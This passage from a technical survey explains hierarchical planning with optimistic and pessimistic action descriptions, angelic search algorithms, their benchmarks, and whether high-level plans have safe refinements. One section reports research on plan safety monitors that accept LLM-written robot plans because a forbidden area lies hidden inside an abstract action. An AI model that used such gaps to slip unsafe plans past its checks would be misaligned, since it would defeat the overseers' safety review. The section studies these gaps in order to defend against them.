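A planner also needs a compact way to store the bounds. Planning researchers usually describe a primitive action in a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. It lists the facts that must hold before the action, those the action makes true (the add list) and those it makes false (the delete list). All other facts stay as they were. *Classical Planning* gives the result of an action $a$ in a state $s$, treated as a set of true facts, as

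$$\text{Result}(s,a)=(s-\text{Del}(a))\cup\text{Add}(a).$$

For HLAs, Marthi and colleagues use a STRIPS-like notation with effects that the planner may choose to bring about. Lascarides marks these with a tilde and reads them as "possibly add" and "possibly delete". In her main example, a traveller goes from home to San Francisco airport, either by driving to the long-term car park and taking a shuttle, or by taking a taxi, which uses up the cash. If we also keep track of where the traveller is, an optimistic description looks like this:

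```
Go(Home, Airport)
  If:               At(Me, Home), Cash, At(Car, Home)
  Add:              At(Me, Airport)
  Delete:           At(Me, Home)
  Possibly add:     At(Car, CarPark)
  Possibly delete:  Cash, At(Car, Home)
```

The traveller will certainly be at the airport. Each of the three possible effects may or may not occur, so the description covers $2^3=8$ states. Only two are reachable: one in which the traveller has cash and the car is in the car park, and one in which the traveller has no cash and the car is at home. The other six include states in which the traveller has both spent the cash and parked the car, and states in which the car is in two places at once.

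A single description can't do better, because the notation treats each fact separately. Three facts give 8 states and $2^8=256$ sets of states, but only $3^3=27$ descriptions, since each fact can only be true, false or open. The two reachable states differ in all three facts, so the only description that contains both leaves everything open. The notation is exact when the choices are independent. If an HLA lets the robot switch a lamp off or leave it on, and then lock a door or leave it unlocked, all four combinations are reachable and two possible effects describe them exactly. Twenty such choices would need only twenty entries to describe about a million states.

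Pessimistic descriptions need more care. Lascarides's recipe keeps only the effects that all refinements share, and this can yield a state that no refinement reaches. Driving and taking a taxi both put the traveller at the airport, but only the taxi uses up the cash and only driving moves the car. If we drop the effects they don't share and read the rest as an ordinary action description, the traveller ends up at the airport with the cash unspent and the car still at home. A planner with this description would accept a plan in which the traveller needs cash at the airport while somebody else uses the car at home.

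We can get a true lower bound by writing down the outcome of one refinement, for instance that the traveller drives, keeps the cash and leaves the car in the car park. This description is correct whenever the car is at home at the start, but it omits the taxi. Listing both outcomes as separate alternatives would make the description exact but longer. More generally, a pessimistic description may contain a "possible" effect only if every combination of the effects it leaves open is reachable.

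The "If" line also matters, because a traveller without a car can still take a taxi, and one without cash can still drive. If the modeller wrote only the description above and treated Go as impossible in all other situations, the optimistic set would be too small for a traveller without a car, and the planner would wrongly reject plans. Go needs further descriptions for those situations.

### Pushing a set through a plan

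If the planner can keep the current set of states as a single description, it can apply the next action in one pass through the action's conditions and effects, however many states the set contains. When the action requires a fact that is open, meaning true in some states and false in others, the planner keeps only the states where it is true. If the required fact is false in every state, no states remain. A certain effect then makes a fact true or false. A possible addition leaves a true fact true and makes a false one open, while a possible deletion leaves a false fact false and makes a true one open.

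Suppose that after Go the traveller buys a ticket, which requires cash and uses it up. Cash is open in the optimistic set, so the planner keeps the four states where it is true and then makes it false. The car's location is still open. If the goal is to have a ticket and leave the car at home, the optimistic set contains a goal state, so the planner can't reject the plan. But the plan can't work, because taking a taxi leaves no cash for the ticket and driving moves the car. The planner detects this only when it replaces Go with its two refinements and rejects both.

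Conditional effects make the calculation harder. Suppose opening a window sets off an alarm if the alarm is on. If an earlier HLA leaves open whether the alarm will be on, the planner has to split the set into two descriptions, one for each case. Twenty such splits can produce $2^{20}$ descriptions, about a million, and the planner is then back to listing cases. It can keep the list short by loosening the bounds. It can merge several optimistic descriptions into one that covers them all, and it can drop some of the pessimistic ones. An upper bound remains true when it grows and a lower bound when it shrinks, so both theorems still hold, but more plans are left undecided.

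### What happened to the downward refinement property

We can define a high-level solution as a plan whose pessimistic set contains a goal state. Marthi and colleagues show that high-level solutions defined through reachable sets automatically satisfy the upward and downward refinement properties.

The downward half is the commitment theorem, which states that every high-level solution has a primitive refinement that reaches the goal. Unlike the guarantee of Bacchus and Yang, it doesn't presuppose that the problem has a concrete solution. For example, suppose we treat "go through B", the move through the permanently locked door, as an HLA. Its reachable set is empty, so its only true pessimistic description is the empty set. It therefore isn't a high-level solution, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

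The planner can also find the refinement without reconsidering the plan. It picks a goal state $s_n$ from the last pessimistic set. The set before it must contain a state $s_{n-1}$ from which the last action can reach $s_n$ according to its pessimistic description, and the planner continues backwards until it reaches $s_0$. On the map, with the pessimistic description $\{5\}$ for Cross, this gives 7, then 5, then 1. This splits the plan into two separate problems, finding a refinement of Cross that leads from 1 to 5 and finding one of Finish that leads from 5 to 7. Both refinements exist if the descriptions are true, and the planner may look for them in either order.

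Fixing the states between actions avoids a difficulty described in the textbook chapter *HTN Representation and Planning*. If a planner refines a later action first, without knowing which state that action will start in, it may pick a refinement that can't follow any refinement of the earlier action. The planner can instead match sets of refinements of the two actions, but according to the chapter, the details are complicated and this isn't always feasible to implement.

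The upward refinement property depends on the optimistic descriptions. If a plan has a primitive refinement that reaches the goal, its optimistic set must contain a goal state, so the planner will never reject it. But the plan may not count as a high-level solution under the pessimistic definition. For example, with the pessimistic description $\{6\}$ for Cross, "Cross, then Finish" can't be proved to work even though it has a concrete solution. A single set gives both the upward and downward properties only when it is exact. With approximations, the optimistic set guarantees the upward property and the pessimistic set guarantees the downward one.

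Wolfe and colleagues likewise write that planners built on such descriptions "automatically possess the downward refinement property". This is accurate, but the modeller still has to write suitable descriptions. Suppose a modeller gives every HLA the empty set as its pessimistic description and the set of all states as its optimistic one. These bounds are true for any hierarchy. Every high-level solution then has a refinement, but only because no plan containing an HLA counts as a solution unless the goal already holds at the start. If the pessimistic descriptions are instead too generous, the planner finds plenty of high-level solutions, but some of them have no refinement. Bacchus and Yang's approach requires someone to show that the hierarchy as a whole has the DRP, whereas this one requires someone to show that each pessimistic description is true and to make it informative enough to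 prove that plans work.

One locked door is enough to violate the DRP for a whole hierarchy. Pessimistic descriptions are better in one respect, because the modeller can write them one action at a time. If an HLA has no useful pessimistic description, plans that contain it remain unproved, but the rest of the hierarchy is unaffected.

The commitment theorem also doesn't guarantee that the planner will have a proof at every intermediate level. Suppose Cross has the true pessimistic description $\{5\}$, but its refinements are further HLAs, "take the upper route" and "take the lower route", that have no pessimistic descriptions. The planner can prove that "Cross, then Finish" works. After it replaces Cross with "take the upper route", the plan still works, but the planner can no longer prove it. For a proof to exist at every level, each state in the pessimistic set of an HLA must also be in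 the pessimistic set of at least one of its refinements.

This condition compares only neighbouring levels, and it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Suppose an HLA called Loiter has itself as its only refinement. It never turns into primitive actions, so its reachable set is empty. But if we give it the pessimistic description $\{7\}$, it passes the test, because its only refinement has the same description. A proof of a lower bound must therefore also show that the refinement process ends. An upper bound doesn't need this extra step. If every HLA's optimistic set contains the optimistic sets of all its refinements, and the optimistic sets of the primitive actions are correct, then every primitive refinement of an HLA ends inside that HLA's optimistic set, however many replacements it took to produce.

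Useful pessimistic descriptions seem hard to find in practice. In the slides on their planner DASH-A*, Wolfe and colleagues say these descriptions are potentially much more interesting than optimistic ones, because a planner can use them to commit to abstract plans. But DASH-A* uses only optimistic descriptions, so it can't accept a high-level plan without working out the details. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that later versions could add pessimistic information "when available".

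### When any choice will do

*HTN Representation and Planning* also uses the word "angelic", but it avoids backtracking in a different way, by making sure that the planner can't choose badly. It calls a hierarchy "downward refinable" if an HLA has at least one suitable refinement in every state that meets its precondition. A plan is "angelically refinable" if, in addition, the stated effect of each action guarantees the precondition of the next. The planner can then pick any suitable refinement of each action, in order, without ever backtracking.

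The basic map shows how much stricter this is. If the stated effect of Cross is only that the robot has crossed, the robot could be at 5 or 6, and Finish can't start from 6. The plan therefore fails the test, even though one of its refinements works. It passes if the modeller narrows the effect of Cross to "the robot is at 5", because the route to 6 is then no longer a suitable refinement. According to the chapter, most planning problems don't meet the condition, but a planner can very quickly solve those that do.

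*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) imposes a similar requirement in a logical framework for describing actions. In a sound abstraction, the high-level and low-level models must match step by step, a relation called bisimulation. An agent can then plan with the high-level model and refine each action when its turn comes. Locations 5 and 6 couldn't both correspond to one abstract state called "across", because Finish is possible from only one of them. The modeller would have to split Cross into two actions, one for each destination, so the abstract plan would specify the destination, which angelic semantics leaves open.

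The stricter conditions are useful when the planner doesn't control the details. If a separate navigation program picks the route of Cross and has no information about Finish, the commitment theorem is little help, because it guarantees only that a good route exists. The robot is sure to reach 7 only if Finish can start from every location the navigation program might take it to.

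## How do planners search with these descriptions, and how much work do they save?

A planner that can prove that some high-level plans work and others fail must still decide which plan to examine next and what to do once it has a proof. The best-known method is angelic search, a textbook algorithm.

### Reject, commit or refine

The planner keeps a queue of plans, which at first contains only the top-level action Act. It takes the plan at the front, computes its optimistic set from the start state, and then does one of four things:

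1. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner discards the plan.
2. If it does contain one and the plan is primitive, the planner returns the plan. Both bounds are exact for primitive actions, so the plan certainly reaches the goal.
3. If the plan still contains HLAs but its pessimistic set contains a goal state, the planner commits to the plan and abandons the rest of the queue.
4. Otherwise it picks an HLA in the plan, makes a new plan for each refinement of that HLA, and puts the new plans at the back of the queue.

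After committing to a plan, the planner works backwards from a goal state through the pessimistic sets and fixes an intermediate state for each action, as in the earlier example that led from 7 to 5 to 1. Each action then becomes a small planning problem with one start state and one goal state. The planner solves this problem with the same algorithm, then moves to the preceding action.

Fixing the intermediate states saves most of the work. If a plan has ten HLAs with five primitive refinements each, the planner examines at most 50 candidates after fixing these states, instead of nearly ten million combinations.

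Without a restriction, the third option could make the planner loop forever. When the planner looks for a refinement of Cross, its first plan is "Cross" itself, which the pessimistic description already guarantees will work. The planner would commit to that plan and then face the same problem again. The algorithm therefore commits only if it is making progress, and the programmer supplies the test for progress.

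In angelic search, a reliable test of progress needs some quantity that shrinks with every commitment, such as the distance still to go. If the planner tests only that the plan has changed, it can loop. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to Navigate from square 1 to square 3. The plan "step left, then Navigate" provably works, because Navigate can reach square 3 from anywhere. After committing to it, the planner has to get the robot from square 0 to square 3. If it then commits to "step right, then Navigate", it is back to the original problem. Wolfe and colleagues' planner SAHTN handles the same kind of loop by switching to an ordinary shortest-path search wherever an action can lead back to itself.

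### The search on the map

On the map with seven locations, suppose the pessimistic description of Cross is $\{5\}$, its optimistic description is $\{5,6\}$, and Finish has exact descriptions. If "Cross, then Finish" is the first plan in the queue, the search goes like this:

| Plan | From | To | Optimistic set | Pessimistic set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, Finish | 1 | 7 | {7} | {7} | Commit, with 5 in between |
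| Finish | 5 | 7 | {7} | {7} | Refine |
| 5-7 | 5 | 7 | {7} | {7} | Return |
| Cross | 1 | 5 | {5, 6} | {5} | Refine |
| 1-2-5 | 1 | 5 | {5} | {5} | Return |

The planner joins the two results into the route 1-2-5-7. If it had checked 1-3-6 before 1-2-5, it would have discarded 1-3-6 because that route doesn't end at 5. On the second version of the map, 1-2-5 and 1-4-5 both solve the last problem, and the planner returns whichever comes first in the queue.

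If a closed door blocks the way from 2 to 5, the pessimistic description $\{5\}$ is false, but the first three rows stay the same. The planner fails only when it gets to Cross, after it has worked out the details of Finish.

By then the planner has discarded its original queue. If that queue held another plan, Detour, that does lead from 1 to 7, the planner never tries it and reports failure on a solvable problem. A planner that kept the old queue could delete the false entry from the description of Cross and then try Detour. But this works only if the failed search ends, and an HLA with infinitely many routes can make it run forever.

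The planner detects a false pessimistic description when it checks each primitive action against its exact model. It does this before returning a plan, so the error can't produce a wrong concrete plan. A robot that starts moving before the planner has refined the whole plan lacks this protection. It might cross to location 5 and only then discover that Finish is impossible. False optimistic descriptions are harder to detect, because the planner discards a working plan and has no reason to return to it.

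### Adding costs

Angelic search accepts the first plan it can prove will reach a goal state. It picks any goal state and any suitable states in between, so the plan may have a far higher cost than necessary. In 2008, Marthi and colleagues added costs to the descriptions so that a planner can also prove that one high-level plan is better than another.

Let $c(s,h,t)$ be the cost of the cheapest primitive refinement of $h$ that leads from $s$ to $t$, or infinity if there is none. An optimistic description now gives a lower bound $\ell$ on this cost and a pessimistic description gives an upper bound $u$:

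$$\ell(s,h,t)\le c(s,h,t)\le u(s,h,t).$$

The earlier descriptions are the special case in which one records only whether a cost is finite. A state lies outside the optimistic set if its lower bound is infinite, and inside the pessimistic set if its upper bound is finite. For a plan of two actions, the planner adds the bounds and takes the cheapest intermediate state:

$$\ell(s,[h_1,h_2],t)=\min_{s'}\big(\ell(s,h_1,s')+\ell(s',h_2,t)\big).$$

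The same rule holds for $u$. Suppose Cross costs between 2 and 4 if it ends at location 5, and Finish costs exactly 1 from there. The plan "Cross, then Finish" costs between 3 and 5. If Detour costs at least 6, the planner can discard Detour without refining either plan.

Angelic Hierarchical A* (AHA*) uses these bounds to apply A* search to high-level plans. A* is a classic algorithm that always extends the option with the lowest estimated total cost, using estimates that never exceed the true cost. As *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) describes it, AHA* repeatedly takes the plan with the smallest lower bound, replaces one of its HLAs with each possible refinement, and computes new bounds. It drops a new plan if an earlier plan with the same remaining actions provably reaches the same states at lower cost.

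The search can stop when the plan with the smallest lower bound is primitive, because that bound is the plan's exact cost and every other plan in the queue costs at least as much. This is guaranteed to happen after finitely many steps only if every action has a lower bound above zero. Otherwise the planner could keep adding actions without raising the plan's lower bound.

### The best plan the hierarchy allows

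AHA* compares only the plans that the hierarchy can generate. A plan is hierarchically optimal if no other plan the hierarchy can generate has a lower cost. On the basic map, Cross has no refinement 1-4-5, so a hierarchically optimal planner never returns that route, even if it has the lowest cost. The tidying robot can't put an object down in a temporary spot, so its hierarchically optimal plan may carry objects in an order with a higher cost than necessary.

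Sampling can also make a planner miss the best plan. If the planner tries only 20 of infinitely many grasp angles, it finds the best plan for those 20. Wolfe and colleagues call a planner hierarchically resolution-optimal if the cost of its plan converges with probability 1 to the hierarchical optimum as the number of samples grows.

Primitive optimality is stronger, and means that no sequence of primitive actions that reaches the goal has a lower total cost. AHA* achieves this only if the hierarchy keeps every primitive plan that could be the best one. In a benchmark where a taxi collects and delivers passengers on a grid, Wolfe and colleagues' hierarchy rules out no optimal plan, so the two kinds of optimality coincide.

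### Looking ahead while acting

An agent often has to act before it has found a complete plan. It can search for a limited time, take the first action of the plan with the lowest estimated cost, and search again from the state it reaches. Learning real-time algorithms also store an estimate of the cost to reach the goal from each state they visit. If a search shows that the estimate is too low, the agent raises it, which keeps the agent from circling in the same dead end.

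Marthi and colleagues' version, Angelic Hierarchical Learning Real-Time A*, looks ahead with high-level actions (HLAs). Suppose an agent has three choices at each step and time to examine about a thousand sequences. With primitive actions it can look six steps ahead, since $3^6=729$. If it instead has three HLAs at each step, and each stands for 20 primitive actions, it can look 120 primitive steps ahead with the same effort. Wolfe and colleagues argue that a household robot learns more by considering what happens if it takes out the trash first than by comparing angles for an arm joint.

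The agent's first move is still a risk, because a low estimated cost doesn't prove that the plan works. If the move is irreversible, such as letting a door lock behind it, a better estimate afterwards won't help. An agent could refuse to make such a move until it had used pessimistic descriptions to prove that the plan works, but it would then sometimes have to stand still.

### Solving each part once

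AHA* treats each combination of choices as a separate plan, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. The slides on DASH-A* give the example of a robot that drops one object and then grasps another. There may be many places to drop the first object and many places to stand when grasping the second. The number of plans is the product of the two, even if the robot can be in only a few different states between the two actions.

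DASH-A* stands for Decomposed, Angelic, State-abstracted, Hierarchical A*. Its first addition is to split a plan into subproblems of the form "get from this state to that one with this HLA" and solve each at most once. Suppose a plan has ten HLAs with five refinements each, and three possible states between each pair of neighbouring actions. The first and last actions give three subproblems each and the eight in the middle give nine each, for a total of 78. AHA* could have to search up to $5^{10}$ combinations of refinements.

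The second addition, state abstraction, comes from SAHTN. The best way to move the arm to an object depends only on the positions of the base, the arm, that object and anything close by. Once the planner has solved this subproblem, it can reuse the solution whenever those positions are the same, even if other objects in the room have moved.

The hardest part of the design is combining this with reachable sets that contain many states. Suppose Cross costs 2 if it ends at location 6 and 4 if it ends at 5, and Finish costs 1 but works only from 5. If the planner treats $\{5,6\}$ as one set, it adds the minimum costs of the two actions and gets 3. No actual plan costs 3, because the cost-2 Cross ends at 6, where Finish doesn't work. DASH-A* keeps such sets whole for as long as it can, since it may discard the plan without needing to split them. When the minimum costs depend on different states,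 it splits the set and carries the split through the later actions. Here it would find a cost of 5 through location 5 and no solution through 6.

### What the experiments measured

Wolfe and colleagues compared these planners in three domains around 2010. The first, "nav-switch", comes from the 2008 work on AHA*. It is a grid where horizontal and vertical steps have different costs, and at certain squares the agent can swap them. The second is the grid world with four tables from the comparison with LAMA. The third is a version of that task for a real robot with a seven-jointed arm, with continuous positions and joint angles. The table gives the median time in seconds over five problems of each size, with a memory limit of 512 MB.

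| Problem | Steps in best plan | SAHTN | AHA* | DASH-A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nav-switch, 500 × 500 squares | 1,003 | 71.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Grid with tables, 3 objects | 72 | 656.8 | 51.0 | 8.0 |
| Grid with tables, 4 objects | 101 | no result | 258.1 | 21.8 |
| Real robot, 3 objects | 42 | 17.8 | 235.3 | 28.7 |

Each planner does badly on some of the problems. SAHTN, which uses no angelic descriptions, is by far the slowest on the two grids but the fastest on the real robot's problems with two or three objects. Wolfe and colleagues attribute the robot result to their optimistic bounds, which were still weak for the robot. AHA* depends on those bounds. With three objects, it evaluated more than 20,000 action models, while SAHTN evaluated 319.

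Good bounds are much easier to write for nav-switch. On an open grid, the minimum cost of a route between two squares is the number of horizontal steps times the cost of each, plus the same product for vertical steps. A planner can compute this without planning the individual steps. Wolfe and colleagues likewise report significant speedups over ordinary A* in an earlier comparison on nav-switch boards of up to about 1,000 squares per side.

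The thesis *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* states that DASH-A* can find hierarchically optimal solutions exponentially faster than earlier algorithms. One can construct problems where this is true. In the grid with tables, DASH-A*'s advantage over AHA* was a factor of about 5 with one object, 4 with two, 6 with three and 12 with four. The advantage grows after the second object, but four sizes are too few to show that it grows exponentially.

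Wolfe and colleagues write that LAMA was several orders of magnitude slower than DASH-A*, but it was 48 times slower on the largest problems for which they report a LAMA result. LAMA also lacked the domain knowledge that DASH-A* got from its hierarchy. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, in *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge*, distinguish classical planners, whose users supply only models of the basic actions, from planners whose users can add knowledge about the domain. Wolfe and colleagues made up for part of this difference by adding constraints to LAMA's version of the problem, so that LAMA had a similar set of states to search.

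Loose bounds can make angelic search slower than ordinary search. In an independent test, Vega-Brown and Roy ran their own version of AHA* on a navigation problem with 10,000 sampled positions. It took 160 seconds, while ordinary A* took 42. It visited fewer positions, 4,758 instead of 7,948, but examined more than twice as many plans. Its HLAs move the robot from one region to the next, and where regions touch, the lower bound on the cost of such a move can be close to zero. Going back and forth then adds almost nothing to a plan's lower bound. If a loop adds only 0.01 and the next alternative's lower bound is 1 higher, the planner tries about 100 loops before it turns to the alternative. When Vega-Brown and Roy changed the algorithm to put off plans that contain loops, the time fell to 4.2 seconds.

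They also tried a variant that accepts any plan costing at most 2.5 times the optimum and uses both upper and lower bounds to decide which plan to examine next. It took 0.7 seconds, and its plan cost only 6 percent more than the best one. This is a rare measurement of a search that uses pessimistic information, which DASH-A* does not use.

### What the savings depend on

Descriptions save the most work when they let the planner determine early whether a plan works. In the earlier example of ten HLAs with five refinements each, suppose the planner can prove that the plan works only after refining the first three. It may have to examine 125 combinations of those three and then 35 candidates for the other seven, or 160 in total. If no proof is possible until all ten are primitive, the planner again faces nearly ten million combinations, and it has computed bounds along the way without saving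 any work.

For decomposition to help, the subproblems also need to be largely independent. Nav-switch has little structure of this kind. On its largest boards, DASH-A* evaluated about a quarter as many action models as AHA*, but spent four times as long on each and finished slightly later. In the grid with tables, decomposition helps because the planner can reuse its work on one object when it plans for the next.

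Crowding reduces this benefit. Suppose the best way to pick up a bottle depends on one neighbouring object, which can be in any of 100 positions. There are then at most 100 versions of the subproblem for each position of the robot and the bottle. With three such neighbours there can be a million versions, and the planner will rarely encounter the same one twice.

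## Does a plan that passes every check between actions have a safe refinement?

Angelic search can commit to "Cross, then Finish" after computing only the states each action can end in. This proves that the robot can reach location 7, but not that it can get there safely.

A plan can pass every check between actions and still have no safe refinement. On the basic map, Cross has the routes 1-2-5 and 1-3-6, and location 2 is forbidden. The reachable set is $\{1\}$ at the start, $\{5,6\}$ after Cross, and $\{7\}$ after Finish. None of these sets contains 2, and the last one contains the goal, so a planner that checks every set for forbidden states accepts the plan. But Finish works only from 5, and the only route to 5 goes through 2, so the plan's only successful refinement, 1-2-5-7, is unsafe.

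### What the sets leave out

This happens because a reachable set contains only the states where an action can end. The sets are the same on both versions of the map, but the plan has a safe refinement only on the second, which adds the route 1-4-5. Any test that uses only these sets is therefore wrong about one of the maps. Tighter bounds would not help, because the sets are already exact.

Splitting Cross into one action per destination, as the framework in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* would require, doesn't help either. "Cross to 5" has the reachable set $\{5\}$ on both maps, whether or not a route around location 2 exists.

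The same error occurs in software for real robots. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose plan for reaching a safe hall contains the single action "go to the hall". The route leads through a construction area that the robot must not enter, but a monitor that compares the listed actions with the rule accepts the plan because the construction area isn't on the list.

Das and colleagues built 28 test cases on small maps, 12 of them with a hazard hidden inside an action. In all 12, the monitor accepted the plan as written and rejected it once a program had spelled out the route. The monitor was also correct on the other 16 cases, which were controls. In another 14 cases, a language-model planner called SPINE wrote the plans and a safety checker called RoboGuard supplied the rules. Two of these plans had a hidden hazard, two listed the forbidden area and five were safe.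 The remaining five produced no verdict because the two programs used different formats for the action "inspect". RoboGuard had the right rule in both hidden cases, but the plan it received left out the event that broke the rule. Since the researchers placed the hazards deliberately, these results show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

Some violations leave a trace in the end state. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learned to turn images and instructions into movements, measures how long violations last. When the robot pushes a bystander object more than 5 millimetres out of place, the object tends to stay there, so a check at the end of the action has a good chance of finding it. But in a typical episode with excessive force, the longest stretch of it lasts one to four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds, and the robot may finish the action in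 an acceptable state. Passing through location 2 is also a brief violation of this kind.

### Two correct proofs that don't add up

One might try to prove success and safety separately. On the basic map, Cross has a refinement that reaches 5, and it also has a refinement that avoids 2. Both statements are true, but they are about different routes, and no route does both. If $r$ stands for a refinement,

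$$\exists r\,\text{Reaches}(r)\ \text{ and }\ \exists r\,\text{Safe}(r)\quad\text{do not imply}\quad \exists r\,\big(\text{Reaches}(r)\wedge\text{Safe}(r)\big).$$

Checking the actions one by one fails for the same reason. Cross has a safe refinement, 1-3-6, and Finish has one too, 5-7, but they can't be joined because the first ends at 6 and the second starts at 5.

Safety rules can also conflict. Suppose location 4 is forbidden as well as location 2 on the second version of the map. The route 1-4-5-7 obeys the rule about 2, and 1-2-5-7 obeys the rule about 4. A checker that tests each rule separately finds a successful refinement both times, although every route to 7 breaks one of the rules.

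The proofs do combine if one of them covers all refinements. Otherwise, the planner has to look for a single refinement that meets all the requirements. There are three ways to build this into the descriptions.

### Removing the forbidden steps

The simplest repair is to make every primitive step into a forbidden state inexecutable. For each primitive action $a$, define a restricted version

$$a_F(s)=\begin{cases}a(s) & \text{if } a(s)\notin F,\\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

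and recompute the reachable sets of all HLAs from these restricted actions. On the basic map, the robot can no longer move from 1 to 2, so Cross can end only at 6. Finish can't start there, the reachable set of the plan is empty, and the planner rejects it. On the second version of the map, the route 1-4-5 survives. The set after Cross is again $\{5,6\}$, the set after Finish is $\{7\}$, and the planner can accept the plan.

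Write $L_n^F$ for the pessimistic set after all $n$ actions of a plan, computed from descriptions that are true for the restricted actions. The commitment theorem then has a safe counterpart:

- **Safe commitment theorem.** If $s_0\notin F$ and $L_n^F$ contains a state in $G$, the plan has a safe refinement.

The proof applies the ordinary commitment theorem to the restricted actions. This gives a sequence of primitive actions that is executable from $s_0$ under the restrictions and ends in $G$. Whenever a restricted action is executable, it leads to the same state as the original action, so the robot can execute the same sequence with the original actions and pass through the same states. The first state, $s_0$, is not in $F$ by assumption. Each later state is the result of a restricted action, so it isn't in $F$ either. The sequence therefore reaches the goal without entering a forbidden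 state, which makes it a safe refinement.

A safe refinement never uses a forbidden step, so it remains executable under the restrictions. So if the optimistic set for the restricted actions contains no goal state, the plan has no safe refinement and the planner can discard it.

Both results need descriptions that are true for the restricted actions. Removing steps can only shrink a reachable set, so an old optimistic description is still a true upper bound, though perhaps a loose one, but an old pessimistic description may become false. On the basic map, $\{5\}$ was a true pessimistic description of Cross before the repair, but afterwards Cross can't reach 5. If a modeller restricts the primitive actions and forgets to update this description, the planner commits to a plan with no safe refinement.

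The planner must also keep the restrictions when it works out the details. On the second version of the map, it can correctly commit to "Cross, then Finish" with 5 in between, and must then find a route from 1 to 5. With the original actions, it might return 1-2-5. The theorem guarantees that a safe route exists, but the planner is certain to find one only if it searches with the restricted actions.

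Planning researchers have automated this repair for plans without HLAs. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) translate problems with rules such as "this must always hold" into equivalent problems without them, so that a standard planner can solve them. Their first method, LiftedTCORE, works out what must be true before each action for the rule to hold after it, and adds this to the action's preconditions. Their second, LCC, adds the rule itself as a precondition of every action. The planner can then reach a forbidden state but can't act from it, and an extra action at the end of the plan checks the last state. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that both translations preserve exactly the valid plans, apart from LCC's extra final action.

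LCC's delay matters more for HLAs. If location 5 were forbidden, Cross's reachable set under LCC's translation would still include 5, and the planner would detect the problem only at the next action. With LiftedTCORE's translation, 5 would never enter the set.

The translation itself takes little time. On 280 problems with added rules, LCC and LiftedTCORE each took less than a tenth of a second on average. The planner LAMA then solved 246 of the problems after LCC's translation and 238 after LiftedTCORE's. Of the 234 it solved both ways, LiftedTCORE's version was faster on 161. But these programs rewrite only primitive actions. With a hierarchy, most of the work is finding new pessimistic descriptions for the HLAs above them.

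### Recording violations in the state

The second repair leaves all steps executable and adds a flag to the state. The flag is set when the robot enters $F$, and no action can clear it. The goal becomes "at 7, with the flag clear".

On the basic map, Cross can now end at 5 with the flag set or at 6 with the flag clear. Finish is possible only from 5, and it takes the robot to 7 with the flag still set, so the plan fails. On the second version of the map, Cross can also end at 5 with the flag clear, and from there the robot can meet the new goal. The flag gives the same answer as removing the forbidden steps, because a state with a clear flag is reachable exactly when the robot can get there without entering $F$. The flag also gives a more useful explanation of failure, because it shows that the robot can reach 7 but only by breaking the rule, whereas removing the steps shows only that the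 robot can't reach 7.

Das and colleagues compared a search that tracked violations with a simple search on a map with the forbidden region removed. They ran both on 30 randomly generated maps of up to 100 regions, using three different limits on route length for each map. The two searches always agreed on whether a safe route existed and how long it was, so tracking violations did not improve the results when the forbidden region was fixed.

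Adding facts to the state does help when the rule depends on history. In another of their cases, the robot may enter a restricted region only after it has visited a checkpoint. A planner that deletes the region from the map loses the safe route, which goes through the checkpoint and then the region. If the planner deletes nothing, the robot can also skip the checkpoint. The state therefore has to include whether the robot has visited the checkpoint. Mantenoglou and colleagues add facts of this kind automatically, for example to require that one block go on top of another only after a third is on the table.

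A counter can replace the flag if some violations are tolerable. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) defines a plan as safe if it is executable and its final danger count is within a limit, which the paper's tests set at zero. Certain actions raise the count when they happen under dangerous conditions, and others, such as cleaning up a spill, can lower it. Lowering the count is sensible if only the remaining danger matters. But for a rule about what must never happen, it brings back the original error, because a plan that causes a danger and later cancels it ends with the same count as a plan that never caused it. The final count can prove that a refinement is safe throughout only if no action lowers it.

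This repair adds a flag to the state for each rule, so ten rules multiply the number of possible states by up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The repair can also loosen the bounds, because the compact notation for HLAs treats each fact separately. After Cross on the basic map, the robot is either at 5 with the flag set or at 6 with the flag clear. These outcomes differ in all three facts ("at 5", "at 6" and the flag), so a single optimistic description that covers both must leave all three open. That description then includes the unreachable state "at 5 with the flag clear", from which Finish would meet the goal, so the planner can no longer reject the plan without refining Cross. Removing the forbidden steps avoids this, since Cross then has only one outcome to describe.

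### Keeping an action inside a region

An HLA's definition can also limit where the robot may go while carrying it out. Vega-Brown and Roy divide the space into overlapping regions and define an action $a_{ij}$ as the set of all paths that stay in region $R_i$ until they end in region $R_j$. If $p(t)$ is the robot's position after a fraction $t$ of the path, then

$$p(t)\in R_i \ \text{ for } 0\le t<1, \qquad p(1)\in R_j.$$

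A planner refines $a_{ij}$ by taking a small step inside $R_i$ and then either continuing with $a_{ij}$ or stopping if it has reached $R_j$. Vega-Brown and Roy use this definition to find short paths, but it is also useful for safety, because if none of the regions in a plan contains a forbidden state, every refinement of the plan is safe.

On the map with seven locations, the modeller could replace Cross with "go to 5 or 6 while staying inside $\{1,3,4,5,6\}$". The basic map then allows only 1-3-6, and the second version also allows 1-4-5. The region rules out location 2, but someone still has to prove that a path exists, because an obstacle may cut a region into two parts with no way between them. Vega-Brown and Roy note that an action in such a region can have no finite upper bound on its cost, so the planner has no pessimistic guarantee that the action will work.

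Convex regions avoid this, because the straight line between any two points lies inside the region. But a cluttered room may need a great many convex regions. Vega-Brown and Roy therefore relax the requirement and allow regions in which the shortest path between two points costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the straight-line distance. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and path length as the cost, two points 10 metres apart always have a path of at most 15 metres between them. This has to hold for the whole robot and anything it carries, since a gap wide enough for the robot may be too narrow for a table. (With a moving arm, it is also hard to check that a region is truly free of collisions.)

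Poorly chosen regions exclude good plans, such as one that takes a safe shortcut briefly leaving the region. The planner can recover such a shortcut by having the robot move through several regions in sequence, provided that together they cover all the safe space. The plan then has to specify which regions the robot passes through, which Cross left open.

### Is every refinement safe?

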